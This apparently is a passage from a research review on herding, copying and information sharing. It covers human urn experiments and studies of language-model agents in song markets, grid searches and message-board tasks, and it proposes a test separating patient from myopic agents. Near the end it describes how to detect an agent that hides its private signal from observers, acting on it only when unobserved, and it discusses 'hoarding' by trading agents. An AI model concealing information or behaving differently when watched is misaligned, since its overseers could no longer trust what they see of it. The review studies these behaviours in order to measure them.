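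When signals were private, there was no clear difference in accuracy between groups of four and groups of eight. When everyone could see all the signals and guesses, the larger groups were right about 10 percentage points more often. This pattern resembles the limit on how fast a group can learn from actions alone, although that limit concerns the distant future. Unlike the people, simulated myopic players still get a small benefit from a larger group over twenty rounds, with 90% right in the last round in groups of eight and 86% in groups of four.

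The experimenters paid for one round drawn at random, $20 for a correct guess and $5 for a wrong one, so a player who guesses the colour she thinks less likely always lowers her expected earnings from that round. If she is 60% sure of green in round 3 and guesses red, her chance of being right in that round falls by 20 points. To make up for this, the others' reactions would have to raise her chance of being right by at least 1.2 points in each of the 17 remaining rounds. The payment rule therefore favours myopic play but doesn't rule out a detour like Anna's. A player who cares only about her expected earnings should give every remaining round the same weight.

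If only the last round counted and everyone used the earlier rounds to share their signals, each person would know 126 of the others' signals when making their final choice.

Agranov and colleagues don't report whether anyone took a detour, but people clearly made ordinary mistakes. In two other versions of the game, everyone saw all eight members' signals, so the best guess was the colour that had come up more often. In the second round, when there were only eight signals to count, about 84% of people made the best guess. Later, when the tally was close, people chose the majority colour 73% of the time if they saw only signals and 79% if they also saw the others' guesses. The guesses add nothing to the signals, so a perfect reasoner would ignore them, but someone who sometimes miscounts can do better by copying people who mostly count correctly.

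A simple model with no patience reproduces the main results. Each simulated player responds to a noisy tally of the signals and to the last guess of one randomly chosen member of the group, and doesn't account for how the others will react. So patience isn't needed to explain how these groups behaved on average, though a few people could have acted patiently without it showing in the averages.

People sometimes copy others too little. Agranov and colleagues note that a 2010 review of experiments in which each person acts once, in turn, found that participants follow their own signals more often than they should.

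### Language models choosing songs

The song markets in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* follow the design of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people could download unfamiliar songs. Each language-model agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw no information about other agents, some saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and some saw those counts with the most popular songs listed first. The experimenters ran 13 models, with 12,960 agents for each.

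Herding was measured by how far the distribution of recommendations moved from that of agents who saw no counts. On average, the agents' distribution moved about nine times as far as in the human data when they saw only the counts, and four times as far when the list was also sorted by popularity. More capable models herded less. With the sorted list, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the distribution for the small Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far as in the human data.

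In 15 of the 16 human markets, later downloads matched the songs' underlying appeal better than earlier ones did. The language-model markets showed no consistent improvement, and with the ordered list the average change was close to zero.

This herding can't be patience, because each agent acted once and had nothing to gain from later agents' choices. It is harder to tell whether the herding was a best response. Titles reveal little about a song, so an agent might sensibly use the counts to decide which lyrics to read. Once it has read the lyrics, other agents' recommendations should matter less, unless it thinks they are better judges. The agents also had no reward for accuracy, so there was no correct amount of herding to compare theirs with.

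The comparison with people is also inexact, because people listened to the songs and could choose how many to try, while the models read the lyrics of exactly four. The results are good evidence that popularity counts strongly affect language models, but weaker evidence that the models herd more than people would in the same task.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* suggests that experimenters can predict some social cascades without modelling any planning. It measures how a single agent responds to the number of its contacts who have shared a post. Those measurements are enough to predict how far posts spread through whole networks of agents and how many initial sharers a post needs to take off. The prediction doesn't depend on why the agents respond as they do, so it could work equally well for agents that reason well and agents that copy out of habit.

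### Copying when there is a right answer

To judge whether a model copies too much, experimenters need to know how strong the evidence is. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private signal and the decisions of one to three advisers, each as accurate as the signal. It estimated how heavily the models weighed each source, on a scale where Bayes' rule prescribes a weight of 1.

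Suppose the model's own signal favours B and two advisers choose A. One adviser's choice cancels the model's signal, so the model should be as confident in A as if it had seen a single signal for A. The last column of the table shows the belief that the estimated weights imply.

| Accuracy of each source | Weight on own signal | Weight on each adviser | Correct belief in A | Implied belief in A |
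|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 55% | 61% |
| 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 70% | 62% |

The paper interprets the first row as a shift towards conformity when evidence is weak. But the implied belief in this example is almost the same in all three rows, so part of the apparent shift may come from models adjusting too little for how accurate the sources are.

The errors in confidence rarely changed the choice. When one option was ahead by a single signal, the models chose it between 85% and 94% of the time, and when it was further ahead they nearly always did. This is mostly myopic best response, with some mistakes when the evidence is close. The models are from 2025 or earlier. Each decision stood alone, so they had no opportunity to be patient.

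### Copying when agents search together

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) studies a fifteen-round game in which sixteen agents search a grid of about 10,000 cells for high payoffs. Each agent sees the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The experimenters used one language model, gpt-oss-120b, and told it to maximise its total payoff. They counted a choice as copying if it was within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice.

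| Player | How often it copied | Correlation between a player's copying and its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, default instructions | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model, told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |
| Two search programs built for such tasks | 74% and 75% | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| People in the original experiment | 54% | 0.69 |

The language model copied more often than people did, but that alone doesn't make it a poor player. The search programs copied about as often as the default model and earned more than either version of it. What the model seems to lack is good judgement about when to copy, since its copying had less to do with its payoff. (The correlation compares players with one another, so it is only an indirect measure of whether they copied good choices.)

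The first round is more informative about patience. With the default instructions, the agents started at the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. A myopic agent has no strong reason to avoid the centre, because nobody has seen a payoff yet. An agent that plans ahead should try a cell that its neighbours won't, since sixteen agents in the same cell learn only one payoff between them. Adding a one-sentence instruction to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

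So the default agents didn't behave like patient agents who understood the game. They may have cared about later rounds but failed to foresee that copies of the same model would make the same choice, or they may just favour the middle of a grid. They could also see their neighbours' payoffs, so there was no private evidence to infer or hide.

In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), ten agents repeatedly choose among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before each choice, an agent may look at a peer's last option and payoff, but the text it writes while deciding whom to look at reduces how much it can write while making its own choice.

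A simple program with a sensible rule for when to look at its peers' choices earned more than the same program working alone. Three language models didn't clearly benefit from seeing their peers. Compared with agents that couldn't, total rewards were 1.5% and 4.0% higher for two of the models and 20.7% lower for the third, GPT-OSS-20B. The agents that could see their peers also wrote more, and their reward per unit of text was 30% to 52% lower.

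Individual acts of copying were usually sound. In 93% of the cases the experimenters could compare, a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied an option better than the best it had found itself. Taking the better option is the myopic best response. But groups of these agents soon stopped trying other options. The agents may have been myopic, because trying an unknown option mainly helps in later rounds. They could also have been patient agents free-riding on each other, as in the drug example, and total rewards can't distinguish these explanations.

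When Qwen3-14B agents could look at peers, they sometimes used up their budget before choosing anything. They made a choice in 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when they worked alone. Jha and colleagues fixed this by reserving part of the budget for the choice, and in a separate test they forced agents to explore on their own. Neither change made agents that could see their peers perform reliably better than agents that couldn't.

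In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised skill files, which are instructions they follow when doing a task. Each agent had its own reward and could copy a peer's file. The experiment used two larger models, and groups running either one were not clearly more accurate than separate agents that used the same amount of computation. Groups running GPT-OSS-120B saved computation by copying, but by the end all five agents were usually using descendants of a single early revision, while separate agents ended with almost five independent lines.

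The other model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did better when its four chances to copy were spread over the experiment than when they all came early. Waiting gave its peers time to find something worth copying. But the experimenters set this schedule, so the result doesn't show whether the model would choose to wait.

### Agents that share and agents that stay silent

The agents in the copying experiments revealed their choices automatically. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whether to share. Five copies of a model each tried to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test a limited number of inputs per function, and its score depended only on its own final predictions. The agents were told about a message board but weren't asked to use it.

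In the main comparison, all five agents had the same functions, and each agent had eight tests per function. If they pooled their results, they would have up to 40 tests per function. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a program that always predicts the average gets about 0.5.

| Model | Messages per group | Effect of the board on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Argon 4 (Google) | About 29 | 0.629 to 0.943 |
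| GPT-6.1 Sol | About 28 | Up by 0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 35 | Up by 0.104 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | About 7 | Little or none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About 5 | Little or none |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | Little or none |

Argon 4 gained the most because its agents seem to have coordinated early. In one run, an agent asked the others to hold off on testing while it found out which inputs mattered, and they then divided up the remaining tests. In a run with the same functions, Astra's agents shared results only after using seven of their eight tests.

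Saving scarce tests for later is a form of looking ahead, so these models can plan within a task and use what others will tell them. But this differs from the patience in Anna's detour, because nobody had to choose a worse action to get information from the others. The agents got a score only at the end, so sending a message took one of their 160 steps but didn't lower any current payoff.

The agents' expectations about each other seem to affect how much they post. When Sol had 16 tests per function, it posted about 3.5 messages per group before any agent read a peer's message, whether or not the agents had functions in common. After an agent had read one, it posted about 8 more per group if the agents had no functions in common and 32 more if they had all their functions in common. An agent that expects useful replies would behave this way, but so would one that tends to answer relevant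 messages.

Agents sometimes shared information when doing so couldn't have helped them. Fable's agents often checked an empty board, solved the task alone and posted a summary at the end, when replies would come too late. When the agents had all functions in common and 16 or 32 tests each, none of their peers read those posts. A patient agent that cared only about its own score would have posted earlier or not at all.

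An agent's silence also has several possible explanations. In another version, the experimenters removed the board and left a request for data in a file in a shared folder. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 came across the request and none wrote a message. Fable agents that declined said, for example, that the request was irrelevant to their task or might not be trustworthy. Other agents thought sharing wouldn't raise their own score. One Terra agent planned to share its data but finished without doing so.

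None of these reasons involves protecting an advantage, and the agents had none to protect in this experiment, because one agent's score didn't affect another's. Agents may sometimes have stayed silent because they reasonably judged that a message wasn't worth a step, but some of the silence was probably a mistake. With only four tests per function, Sol and Astra had the most to gain from pooling, but they rarely asked for specific data and gained little.

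### When exploring helps everyone

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied which agents could see each other's past actions. In one of their games, a bandit game, ten agents each choose between a safe option that pays 10 and an option whose payoff is unknown until someone tries it. The unknown option pays 24 but costs 8 to use, for a net payoff of 16. Exploring is a public good because one agent's trial informs the rest.

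The agents earned more when they saw more of each other's actions. Their total payoff, with later rounds discounted slightly, was 1,823 when they saw nobody else's actions and 2,031 when they saw everyone's. It would have been about 2,050 if they had all used the better option in all twenty rounds, and about 1,280 if they had all stayed with the safe option.

Trying the unknown option first may require patience, since it is a risk that benefits later rounds. Later choices didn't require it, because the agents got a summary after each round that included the best reward anyone had found. Once one agent had tried the option, the others could work out that it was better, and choosing it was then the myopic best response. Without links to their peers, many agents apparently failed to work this out. Seeing others choose the option probably helped them correct a mistake, as it did for the people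 who miscounted signals.

In a second game, each agent can contribute up to 20 tokens to a shared pool. Each token returns 0.5 to the agent that contributes it and 5 to the group, so the myopic best response is to contribute nothing. The reported payoffs imply that the agents contributed about 66% of their tokens when they saw nobody's actions and 29% when they saw everyone's. Seeing more actions brought them closer to the myopic best response here too, but the group ended up worse off.

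Ilami and Heydari found that in all six of their games, agents changed their actions in response to the peers they could see. They didn't test whether an agent also behaves differently when others can see *it*, which is what would matter for patience. All the agents were copies of one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, so stronger models may behave differently.

### A test that would separate patience from myopia

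The earlier suggestion for measuring a model's patience was to vary how many rounds remain and whether others can see its choice, while keeping the payoffs of the current choice the same.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that product A is better than product B. It earns 1 point in each round for choosing the better product, but learns its score only at the end. Three programmed players each have a private signal that is right 70% of the time. If the agent chooses A in the first round, the players choose A for the rest of the game. If the agent chooses B, each player follows its own signal in the second round, and the agent sees their choices. From the third round on, the agent can follow the majority of the three signals and be right 78.4% of the time instead of 60%.

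Choosing B first lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2, then raises it by 0.184 in each round from the third on. In a second version of the game, the programmed players can't see the agent's choice and always choose A.

| Rounds in the game | Net gain from choosing B first if others respond | Net gain if they can't see the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.016 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.168 | −0.2 |
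| 10 | 1.272 | −0.2 |

A myopic agent chooses A in every version. A patient agent that gives all rounds equal weight chooses B only if others respond and the game has at least four rounds. An agent that makes random mistakes sometimes chooses B, but about equally often in every version. Asking the agent how likely it thinks A is would also help show whether an odd choice was deliberate.

An agent might choose B to help the others reveal their signals, or because it tends to disagree when others are watching. To check this, the experimenter can let the others see the agent's choice and respond, but hide their responses from the agent. If the agent still chooses B, it isn't doing so to learn from them.

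The experimenter should run the test both with and without an explanation of how the programmed players respond. If the agent chooses B only when it gets the explanation, it is willing to give up some payoff for information but hasn't worked out the detour on its own. To predict the agent's behaviour in an ordinary deployment, a user needs the result from the test without the explanation.

The urn experiment would make an easier first test. Groups of eight language-model agents could play it with a score only for the last round, so that revealing their signals in earlier rounds wouldn't lower their score. If they were right over 99% of the time in the last round, instead of the roughly 90% expected from myopic players, they would probably have learned to broadcast their signals. If they didn't learn to do this, it would be surprising for them to take a detour that required giving up some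 reward.

A similar comparison could detect withholding. An experimenter would give an agent a signal for A in some runs and for B in others, keeping everything else the same. If the agent's choices depended on the signal only when nobody could see them, it would be hiding the signal from its observers. On a message board, the experimenter could vary whether a peer's success lowers the agent's own score. A model that falls silent only when its peers compete with it is probably protecting its score, while one that stays silent in both versions probably isn't.

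### How close existing experiments come

No experiment discussed here varies both conditions while keeping the current payoffs fixed, but several vary one of them.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran prediction markets of three, six or nine rounds. Three language-model traders with different private signals took turns to trade and could post public messages. Some were told to maximise their payoff in the current round only, and others to also count all the later rounds in which they would trade. The instruction made no significant difference to the market's accuracy. This result alone is weak evidence about patience because, in theory, perfectly rational traders in these markets will pool their information under either instruction.

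The traders sent public messages and also wrote private notes for their own later turns. In 99% of markets, the public messages were shorter on average than the private notes. Galanis calls this hoarding, but the private notes may be longer just because they contain the traders' calculations. The gap was also no larger among traders given the forward-looking instruction.

Competing traders who plan ahead may have reason to keep a signal to themselves until their last turn. But the traders here weren't responding to the actual time remaining. They revealed their signals more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if they expected the market to close, and they did this in rounds 3 and 6 even when the market lasted nine rounds. The first two traders didn't reveal more on their own last turns. The same trader moves in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so its place in the order may also explain the pattern.

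Most of those traders were small or fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. A few months later, Galanis tested stronger models. They pooled information more often in the three easier kinds of market, so they may also plan better.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that models were similarly insensitive to the round in a game where players contribute to a shared pool. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. But when the instructions made the last round explicit, the models didn't contribute less in it, although nobody could reward or punish them afterwards. They seemed to respond to the type of game, not the number of rounds left.

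This may not hold for other models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark in which 25 models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. Some models also discuss the future explicitly. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents play a repeated game in which they can attack or do nothing. In its private reasoning, Claude Sonnet described doing nothing as a way to signal cooperation and test whether a lasting pattern was possible. Another agent took the unknown length of the game as a reason to attack at once.

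These results suggest that some models can give weight to later payoffs. But as in the donation game, an agent may cooperate to get cooperation in return rather than to learn. The test with three programmed players removes that motive, because the players' choices affect the agent only through the information they provide.

The closest match on who can see whom is a 2020 experiment with people by Evdokimov and Garfagnini. As Agranov and colleagues describe it, the experiment put people in pairs, gave each person a new private signal every round, and varied whether both, one or neither could see the other's guesses. The average quality of the guesses was about the same in all three cases, so there is no sign that patience made a large difference. But a few deliberate wrong guesses early on could have led to better ones later without changing the average much. Finding them would require comparing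 each guess with the myopic best response, separately for people whose partner could and couldn't respond.
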